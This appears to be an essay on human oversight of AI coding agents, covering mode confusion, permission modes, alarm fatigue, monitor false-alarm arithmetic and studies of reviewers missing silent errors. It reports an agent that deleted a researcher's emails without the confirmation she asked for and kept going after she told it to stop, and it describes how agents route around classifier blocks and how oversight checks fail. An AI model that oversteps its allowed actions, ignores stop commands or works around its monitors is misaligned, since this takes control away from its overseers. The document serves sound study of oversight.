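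A separate radio navigation receiver would have revealed the drift, but the officers did not compare its position with the GPS position. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the first buoy of the approach to Boston and mistook it for that one. The next officer on watch did not see the second buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts also reported lights that did not belong on the route. The Safety Board blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's training and the design of the bridge system. An officer who knew what "DR" meant and happened to look could have uncovered the error at any time in the 34 hours.

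### Comparing two diagrams

A designer can search for traps like this before they affect an operator. In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method for comparing how a machine works with how its operator thinks it works. The designer first draws the machine as a state diagram, with a circle for each internal state and an arrow for each event that moves it between states. A second diagram shows what the operator has learned from the manual, training and display. It is simpler because the operator treats many internal states as one mode.

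The designer then runs the two diagrams side by side. Let s be the machine's state, u the mode in the operator's diagram, and π(s) the mode to which state s really belongs. Both begin in agreement, so π(s) = u. Each event moves s along an arrow in the machine's diagram and u along an arrow in the operator's diagram, or leaves u where it is if the operator's diagram has no such arrow. If any sequence of events leads to a pair in which

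π(s) ≠ u

the operator believes the machine is in one mode while it is in another. Degani and Heymann call this an error state. They also look for changes that the machine can make but the operator's diagram lacks, and for changes that the operator's diagram promises but the machine will not make. The crew of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983, seem to have relied on a change that did not happen. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, attributes the loss in part to the pilots' failure to recognise that their autopilot had stayed in heading mode and had not passed into navigation mode.

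A computer can carry out this search for every possible sequence of events. The result does not depend on how careful the operator is, and even someone who has memorized a faulty manual will end up in the error state. A simplified diagram is acceptable, since nobody could work with the complete one, as long as it lets the operator tell which of the modes that matter to the task comes next.

### Permission modes in a coding agent

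A designer could examine Claude Code's permission modes in this way. The table gives a simplified state diagram of four of them, for an agent trying to run a command that deletes one of the shop's tests.

| Mode | What happens to the command | What ends the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The developer gets a permission prompt, unless a standing rule already allows the command | The developer switches |
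| Plan | The agent proposes the deletion in a plan and waits | The developer approves the plan or switches |
| Auto | A classifier allows or blocks it | The developer switches, or the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session |
| Bypass | It runs without a prompt | The developer switches |

Suppose the developer's own diagram is the same but lacks one arrow, because she believes that only she can change the mode. She selects auto, asks the agent to tidy the test folder and goes home. The classifier blocks a command, and the agent tries another way. After the third block in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approval, as Anthropic explains. The software is now in manual mode while the developer's diagram is still in auto, so the pair is an error state. In the morning, she finds that the agent has hardly tidied the folder and is waiting for her to answer a question.

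She could not have predicted this from the word "auto". If an allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, that count can be zero, one or two while the session total is anywhere from zero to 19. That makes 57 possible combinations, all under the same label, and whether the next block ends the mode depends on the current combination. She needs to know that the fallback exists, though not all 57 combinations, and a message when it happens would help.

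This surprise wastes a night's work but does no other harm, because the software falls back to asking a person. Another difference between the modes is riskier. Suppose the developer once created a rule that allows every Python command. In manual mode the rule applies, so a Python script that deletes tests runs without a prompt. In auto mode Claude Code sets aside such broad rules, so the classifier checks the script. The rule applies again as soon as she switches to another mode. She may therefore switch from auto to manual to be safe and remove the only check on Python scripts. Anthropic does not specify whether the automatic return to manual approval also restores such rules. If it does, three blocks in a row could remove that check without any action by her.

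The developer's diagram may also contain a change that the software will not make. She might think that an agent in auto mode will upload the shop's customer records to an outside site if she explicitly permits it. The classifier is designed never to approve sending private data out this way, so she would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### Other hidden changes

Permission modes at least have names, but other things that change an agent's behavior may have no label on the screen, or one that the user has no reason to check.

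An overseer may not know which mode the agent starts in. When auto mode became Claude Code's default on individual and team plans in August 2026, Anthropic announced the change and arranged a notice in the product. But someone who dismissed the notice and opened a new session out of habit could still have expected the agent to ask before acting. Enterprise customers kept the old default for longer, so a developer could also have one default at work and another at home.

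The software behind the agent can change as well. In August 2025 a routing fault at Anthropic sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. Anthropic reported that September that about 30 percent of the people using Claude Code during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. They had selected the same model as before and could notice the difference only in the quality of the work. Sarter and Woods had already found that different versions of flight management software caused difficulties for crews, but cockpit software changes far less often.

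Agents can also lose information during a task. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long session approaches the limit, coding agents commonly replace the earlier part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent continues without it, although the user remembers giving it and may still be able to see it in the session. Instructions can also be lost when an agent hands part of a task to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own context. The subagent has only the instructions that the first agent passes on, and the user may see only its final result. The user is then mistaken about the agent's state, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* were when they thought the receiver still had its satellites.

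The comparison with cockpits holds for permission settings but not for much of an agent's other behavior. An autopilot in the same mode with the same inputs does the same thing every time, so a pilot who knows the modes well can predict it. A coding agent with the same settings and the same request may repair the discount code one day and delete the test the next. Its behavior depends on everything in its context and partly on chance, and nobody can list all the possible contexts. Even the permission layer is only partly predictable in auto mode, because a model evaluates each action in its circumstances. It may allow a command that sends code to the shop's private repository and block the same command when the repository is public.

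An overseer can learn from the permission mode what an agent may do without asking her, but very little about what it will do. She might know perfectly well that the agent is in bypass mode and still have no idea that it is about to delete a test. Degani and Heymann's method can find faults in the controls around an agent, but it cannot establish that an overseer understands the agent itself.

### From startle to a new explanation

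When a system does something unexpected, the overseer has to work out what is happening, often while it continues. In 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues published a model of this process for pilots, based on earlier research. They distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a fast physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and it can disrupt whatever the person was doing. Surprise is the reaction to a mismatch between what a person perceives and what they expected, and it can occur without startle.

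In their model, people understand events through a frame, a mental structure that links what they perceive to an explanation and to suitable actions. People can fit a small mismatch into their existing frame, but a large one requires a new frame, which takes effort to find. They have to notice that the old explanation has failed, look for information that would support another and test whether it fits. Stress interferes with this by drawing attention to whatever is most striking and away from a deliberate search. Without a working frame, people struggle to tell which information is relevant, which adds to the stress.

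Air France flight 447 is an extreme example. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the final report of the French investigators, the BEA, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from "normal law", which prevents the pilots from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. One of the two pilots in the cockpit read out the message about this change, but they did not discuss what it meant. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that the wings no longer produced enough lift.

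The incorrect speed readings lasted less than a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. About two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying said he had the impression they were going at a crazy speed, and he briefly extended the speedbrakes, which would make sense only if the aircraft were flying too fast. The feedback also became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the system rejected the data and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, valid data returned and the warning resumed. The captain, who had returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the disconnection, could not make sense of the situation either. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

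The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, and that startle played a major part in their loss of control of the flight path. This fits Landman and colleagues' model, although one accident cannot confirm it. For people who oversee agents, surprise is more relevant than startle, because a deleted file makes no noise that would startle them. But a developer who believes the agent is tidying up will interpret the next few signs to fit that belief, as the pilot did when he believed he was flying too fast.

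### Taking over

Barshi describes people who control a machine directly as "in the loop", and those who supervise it and must be ready to intervene as "on the loop". A person with neither control nor feedback is "out of the loop". Supervisors can end up out of the loop while still formally in charge, and then have to take over a task they have not been following.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects people's ability to take over when it fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with a simulated expert system, at five levels of automation ranging from no help to a system that decided everything itself. Then the system failed and they had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without help. They had perceived the basic facts about as well, but understood less of what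 the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants passively receiving answers instead of actively working on the problem. Participants were less impaired at levels where they had still taken part in the decisions.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this general kind. More automation improved performance and lowered workload while it worked, but worsened performance when it failed. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Its committee expects people to be furthest out of the loop when AI handles a whole function, from gathering data to acting. It also found that intermediate levels of automation help, but generally not enough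 to solve the problem.

Onnasch and colleagues did their analysis before today's agents existed. These agents select actions and carry them out, which puts them well past the point at which the researchers found the losses. An overseer has time to catch up when reviewing finished work, but may not when the agent is still running and its actions are hard to reverse.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an AI safety researcher in that position. She had told an open-source agent to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without doing so and continued after she told it to stop.

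Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. In terms of the state diagrams, the researcher's picture included a state in which the agent waits for confirmation, but the software around the agent did not hold it there. An instruction is part of the model's input. The model may follow it a hundred times and then not follow it, and nothing outside the model blocks the action. In a permission mode that requires approval, by contrast, the software withholds the command until the user answers. Yan does not give the cause of the failure. The agent might have lost the instruction, or still had it and acted against it. Either would have looked the same to the researcher as she watched her messages disappear.

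The researcher understood that the agent was deleting her mail, but her attempt to take over failed because her command to stop had no effect. The crew of flight 447, by contrast, had working controls but did not understand their situation. An agent can go on deleting while its user looks for another way to stop it. Pilots learn in advance how to disconnect the autopilot, and the equivalent for an agent with access to a mailbox is to know beforehand how to shut down its program or withdraw its access. Neither method depends on how the model responds to a message.

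## Alarm fatigue and permission prompts that people stop reading

If the software around the agent had held each deletion until the researcher answered a prompt, she could have refused the first one. But it would also have prompted her about every harmless step before that, and people tend to stop reading prompts after many that need nothing from them. Hospital staff know this as alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly to alerts after many that needed no action.

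### Why most alerts are false when errors are rare

Suppose the online shop's agents take 100,000 actions in a year, 100 of which are dangerous. A monitor that flags 95 percent of the dangerous actions and only 5 percent of the safe ones will raise 95 real alerts and 4,995 false alarms, because 99,900 of the actions are safe. About one in 54 of the alerts that reach the developer is real.

The general rule is

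real alerts / false alerts = (p / (1 − p)) × (h / f)

where p is the base rate, h is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, and f is the share of safe actions that it flags. A dangerous action is 19 times as likely as a safe one to set off this monitor (95 / 5), but safe actions are 999 times as common. The rarity outweighs the monitor's skill, and the developer gets about 53 false alarms for each real alert.

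*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this argument about devices that warn drivers of a crash. Crashes are so rare that most warnings will be false, even if the device detects nearly every impending crash and rarely goes off in safe traffic. The table applies the same arithmetic to the shop's 100,000 actions.

| What raises an alert | Real alerts | False alarms | Share that are real |
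|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor above | 95 | 4,995 | 1 in 54 |
| A monitor that also catches the last five dangerous actions | 100 | 4,995 | 1 in 51 |
| A monitor with a tenth of the false alarms | 95 | about 500 | 1 in 6 |
| A prompt before every action | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the false alarm rate and barely on how many dangerous actions the monitor catches. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 1,000 safe actions. The bottom row is close to Claude Code's former default for actions that changed a file or ran a command.

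Real monitors can do better than the one in the example. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees, and missed 17 percent of 52 real dangerous ones. At the shop's invented base rate, that would give 83 real alerts and about 400 false ones, so about one alert in six would be real. The classifier's fast first stage flags 8.5 percent of safe actions, and if it were used alone, only one alert in 92 would be real. A slower second stage clears most of these false alerts but also lets more dangerous actions through. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually tries another way, so a false alarm rarely takes up a person's attention.

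### What intensive care alarms consist of

Hospitals have dealt with frequent alarms for decades. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

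Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm. One patient with a weak signal accounted for 45 percent of the alarms, so the figure might have been quite different in another month. But false alarms were also common in an older count of 2,176 alarms in a children's unit, which *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes. There, 68 percent were false, staff had set off another 26 percent while handling the patient or equipment, and only 5 percent led to a change in treatment.

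An alarm can also be correct but require no action. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, so the alarm could not safely be switched off.

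Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed patients' rooms in a children's hospital to distinguish false alarms from correct alarms that needed no action. They called an alarm valid if it described the patient's state correctly, and actionable if it also led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 76 percent of alarms were valid but only 13 percent were actionable, so nearly two thirds were correct but needed no action. On the general ward, 39 percent were valid and 1 percent were actionable, so most alarms there were false.

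The difference matters because a more accurate monitor removes only the false alarms. One patient in San Francisco with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, and the alarm limit was 130. The monitor was measuring correctly, and a nurse could have prevented many of the alarms by raising the limit.

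Most permission prompts resemble that patient's alarms. When Claude Code asks to delete a temporary file, the prompt correctly describes the action, but the developer doesn't mind the deletion. To avoid such prompts, she needs a rule about which deletions matter, not better detection of deletions. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, make a similar distinction between random alarms that a driver can't interpret and alarms about a situation that the system treats as hazardous but the driver does not.

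The number of alerts is a separate cause of alarm fatigue. The shop's developer would need about 85 hours to spend one minute on each of the 5,090 alerts, even if every alert were real and urgent. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), staff in three Swedish emergency departments said they sometimes ignored alarms because several sounded at once or because they were busy with another task.

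### Slower responses, and to which alarms

Until recently, there was little evidence from real hospitals, rather than laboratories, that alarms wear people down. Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses took to reach a patient's room when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no staff present. They also counted how many of that patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. In intensive care, the median response took 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least about 18 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms and over 57 minutes after 80 or more.

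The study covered 36 nurses, too few to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were. A busy nurse might hear more alarms and arrive later even without alarm fatigue.

Slow responses are not necessarily careless either. In a later study at the same hospital, 38 nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond to alarms. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the nurses responded to those in about a minute on average, as HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced nurses in 8.8, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The more experienced nurses may have been fatigued, or may have known which alarms could wait.

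Swedish emergency departments showed a similar pattern. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less serious ones after 132 seconds. Responses to the most serious alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while responses to less serious ones slowed by one second for about every five. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false, but the extra alarms seem to have reduced attention mainly to those that staff thought could wait.

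### Crying wolf

One nurse in the Swedish study compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf". In laboratory experiments, people tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms have proved true, so if a quarter are real, they answer roughly a quarter. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described this in 1995 as probability matching.

Matching is a poor strategy if all alarms look alike. The expected benefit of checking is then the same for every alarm, so a person should check all of them if that benefit outweighs the effort and none if it doesn't. If the shop's developer matched, she would answer about 95 of her 5,090 alerts, and on average fewer than two of those would be real. Although the monitor flags 95 of the 100 dangerous actions, she and the monitor together would stop fewer than two.

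Whether she should answer every alert depends on how much a missed error costs. If one alert in 54 is real and, as before, each check costs $3 and catches 80 percent of errors, checking them all pays off once a missed error costs more than about $200.

Nurses do better than blind matching because alarms differ in sound and nurses know their patients. Permission prompts offer fewer clues. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line. A command that wipes a database can look much like one that wipes a test copy.

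A permission prompt also differs from an alarm because the agent waits for an answer. A nurse who ignores an alarm arrives late or not at all, but a user can't get on with the work until she answers the prompt, and the quickest answer is to approve. Fatigue with prompts should therefore show up as hasty approvals.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what it presented as a coding study, in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave them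 to auto mode's classifier.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **The tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The people added little as a second check because they rarely caught what auto mode missed. Auto mode would have let about 11 percent of the dangerous commands run, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out. The people refused six of those 116 commands, about 5 percent, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89 to 89.6 percent.

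The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This fits the cry-wolf effect, since testers had learned from the earlier prompts that prompts are harmless, but it also fits tiredness. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If testers who click through quickly reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, they would lower the late refusal rate even if nobody's attention declined.

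The low catch rate may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and any who assumed the test environment couldn't be harmed were right. Someone working on her own shop would have more reason to read the prompts. She would also know what she had agreed to, which a tester given someone else's task and a swapped command would not. In its March article, Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a real dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

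Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in the article that announced it as the new default. The article doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. Without these false-alarm counts, the experiment can't show to what extent the testers failed to recognize danger and to what extent they were just unwilling to object. Auto mode's lead is unlikely to come entirely from a greater readiness to block commands, though, because Anthropic had measured its false-alarm rate at 0.4 percent in March.

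Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The other comparison comes from outside Anthropic. In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each action, using automated review or writing their own rules. The self-written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the experiment, reports that a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead. This was also a simulation, but it makes it less likely that the testers' poor result was specific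 to Anthropic's vendor or commands.

Anthropic still recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves when the stakes of changing a live system are high.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

Careful and careless users can both produce the 97 percent approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's prompts. Suppose two developers each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous actions. One reads carefully and refuses nine of the dangerous actions and 21 harmless ones that she doesn't want. The other refuses 30 at random and probably stops none of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97 percent, so telling them apart requires knowing which actions were dangerous, as the experimenters did.

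When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for single actions. These users are therefore willing to object to an agent. But plans come up less often, contain more to disagree with, and invite revision, so a user may reject one because she has thought of something better. The gap suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show how many approvals of single actions were careless.

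The 97 percent describes only the prompts that users had left in place, and many users had found ways to avoid prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were so broad that almost any command could pass. Sixty-two percent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* warns that rules letting commands run without asking silently widen what the agent may do, as the shop developer's rule for all Python commands did.

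Letting an agent run without permission prompts can still be a deliberate choice. Anthropic found that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more. According to The Decoder, new users automatically approved everything in about 20 percent of sessions, which rose to more than 40 percent after some 750 sessions, and interruptions rose from 5 to 9 percent of turns. Experienced users seem to have shifted some of their attention from approving steps to watching for trouble.

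The same ambiguity affects the review of finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22 percent from the first tenth to the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rise was also more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date, which counts against it having happened only because the agents improved.

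Yu and colleagues think reflexive habit explains the pattern best, since reviewers who only trusted the agents more would have inspected the code as closely as before. But the number of comments depends on the faults reviewers find as well as their effort, so better code would also get fewer comments. They had no measure of the code's quality and accept that they can't rule out justified trust.

This ambiguity can become a risk when software learns from approvals. After interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. If a product offers to remember the answer after ten quick approvals, it may save a choice that the user made out of impatience.

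### Reports of damaged files

A prompt can also fail when the user reads all of it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports about 13 products from February 2024 to March 2026. In these reports, agents had destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or users or security researchers had found a weakness that would let an agent do so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the cases, often alongside mistakes by the model or gaps in the software around it.

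In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since a session could otherwise involve hundreds of prompts. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. In 31 reports, some of which also belong to the first group, the agent did ask, but the prompt did not show what the action would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even a developer who reads the request carefully will probably approve it, because the screen shows nothing else and she has little reason to refuse.

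These two groups need different remedies. Fewer prompts might have kept the first group of users from switching them off, but would not have helped people who saw only the name of a script. Those people needed to see what the script would do, and experiments such as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) have begun to compare what a prompt should show. The counts can't establish how common either problem is or how often prompts work, because people publicly report disasters, not the prompts they read and refused in time.

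Zhong and colleagues also reproduce a prompt that combines both problems. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a dense line of shell code in which the replacement was one of several commands. One option approved the request and also stopped Codex from asking about that editing command again, so a user who had struggled to read the line could use one keystroke to avoid having to read the next one.

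## Checks that do not test what went wrong

The Codex user could skip the next line of shell code with one keystroke. Other overseers read, run and test an agent's work but still miss the error, because their checks would have given the same results whether or not the error was there.

### What a result can show

A check helps only if its result would probably differ when the error is present. Bayes' rule, which also underlies the calculation of how many alerts are real, makes this exact:

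odds that the work is right, after the result = odds before × P(result if the work is right) / P(result if the work is wrong)

If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1 and the overseer learns nothing from the check, however long it took. Repeating it ten times doesn't help, since ten ratios of 1 multiply to 1.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers a task in which a coding agent had to write code that calculates what each member of an organisation owes. The code should add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. In one version, the agent's code ignored refunds. The table shows three checks of that code, with invented amounts.

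| Check | Total if the code is right | Total if the code ignores refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the supplied case, with approved charges of $30 and $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Enter a cancelled charge of $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Enter an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The first check always produces $50, whether or not the code ignores refunds, so the programmer learns nothing about refunds from it. The second check is sensible and would expose code that bills people for cancelled charges, but it can't expose this error. The third check always gives a total of $0 if the code is right and never does if the code ignores refunds, so a single run shows which is true. Each check can reveal only particular errors, and an overseer usually has to think of what could go wrong before she can choose a check that would reveal it.

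Most checks fall in between. Suppose the programmer asks the agent whether its code is correct, and it answers yes 98 percent of the time when the code is right and 90 percent of the time when it is wrong. If she began with even odds, a yes raises the chance that the code is right only from 50 to 52 percent, even though asking looks like verification.

### Seventy-one silent errors

The refund task was one of six short Python tasks in the experiment. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. In each task, the agent wrote one function. Its code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent error that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In the other two, it had an error that made those checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question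 the agent. They had to get the supplied checks to pass before handing in the work, but the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The warning was accurate. The agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks. The supplied checks passed all of the correct code and half of the wrong code, so code that passed was as likely to be wrong as right. Participants did not know these proportions.

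Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each attempt got. Participants readily identified the errors that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors (39 percent).

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Why the others did not |
|---|---|---|
| The code has a silent error | 71 | |
| The participant makes some extra check | 65 | 6 relied on the supplied checks alone |
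| A check addresses a risk in this task's requirements | 40 | 23 had only generic checks, and 2 reached a fix by another route |
| A check produces evidence of the error | 35 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| The participant recognises the error | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| The participant fixes it | 26 | 4 did not manage a working repair |

The two fixes by another route bring the total to 28. Only six of the 43 failures came from doing nothing extra. More than half came from generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" the solution without naming anything to look for. Participants who aimed a check at one of the task's requirements usually went on to fix the error. Those who did not spot the error by reading the code had to create the evidence themselves, whereas the developer in the shop example only had to open the diff to see the deleted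 test.

One participant recalled assuming that the solution was correct after the tests and the supplied checks passed. Another considered what the passing checks had not covered, and noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, although the task required the code to treat "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same label. When that participant tried mixed case, the code failed.

Some participants also let the agent choose the checks. One asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work if the user knows what the tests cover. But an agent that has misunderstood refunds may well write a test that expects the wrong total, and the code will pass because it contains the same mistake.

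The 39 percent figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, so it is not a general estimate of how often programmers catch errors. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error in a timetable task, where the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes but also merged classes that ran back to back. Participants had to try a class that started at the exact minute another ended to see this error. The tasks were also short and had no consequences, and one participant admitted putting in less effort for that reason. The experiment had no group that reviewed the same code without supplied checks, so it can't show how much the passing result itself discouraged people from looking further.

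### What predicted a catch

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix one (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the error, so a manager would learn very little by asking a reviewer whether they are sure.

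Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked better when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent errors and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher on the task where they succeeded. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because those who generally claimed to be more thorough did not necessarily check more.

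Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that gap must result from the catch itself, because repairing and retesting code takes time. Spending longer also didn't ensure success, since almost everybody failed the timetable task, which took longer on average than the refund task. Participants went without typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks they got right and 43 percent on those they got wrong, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and the distance they moved the cursor made no difference, so ratings based on activity could easily favor the busiest reviewer over the most careful one.

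Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed multi-step work to AI agents were no better at catching the agent's errors than people who rarely did.

The researchers also used smart glasses to record eye movements and a watch to record pulse and breathing. Eye movements differed between caught and missed errors in the pooled data, but not when the researchers compared each person's caught errors with the same person's missed ones. Pulse and breathing did not differ between caught and missed errors.

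### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 other people about their everyday use of AI. One recalled that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment could show whether this kind of alertness lasts.

Participants caught about 40 percent of silent errors whether or not they had already met a visible failure in that round. The timing seemed to matter more. When the silent error came in the task right after the visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 (50 percent). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9 percent), possibly because a single success was enough to make them relax.

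The 9 percent comes from only six people, and two more catches would have raised it to 27 percent. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and was one of many comparisons in an exploratory analysis, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and it is too weak to design a review schedule around yet.

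The improvement between the two halves of the session is based on more data. Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had fared, and then did three more. They fixed 27.8 percent of the silent errors in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second. They made extra checks about equally often, in 92 and 91 percent of tasks, but the checks were better in the second round. The share of tasks in which a check addressed a relevant risk rose from 50 to 63 percent, and the share in which a check produced evidence of the error rose from 42 to 57 percent. Participants also became better at reading the evidence. They recognised the error in 11 of the 15 first-round tasks where a check had exposed it, and in 19 of 20 in the second round.

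They may have learned this from seeing their results or from practice with the agent. One participant who had failed a task in the first round began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Someone who knows that an experimenter has planted errors has a reason to search for them that people don't have in ordinary work. Even then, participants missed about half of the silent errors, and their confidence hardly fell.

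### Errors of omission and commission

Long before coding agents existed, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. They distinguished two errors it can cause. In an error of omission, a person fails to act on a problem because the system did not point it out. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

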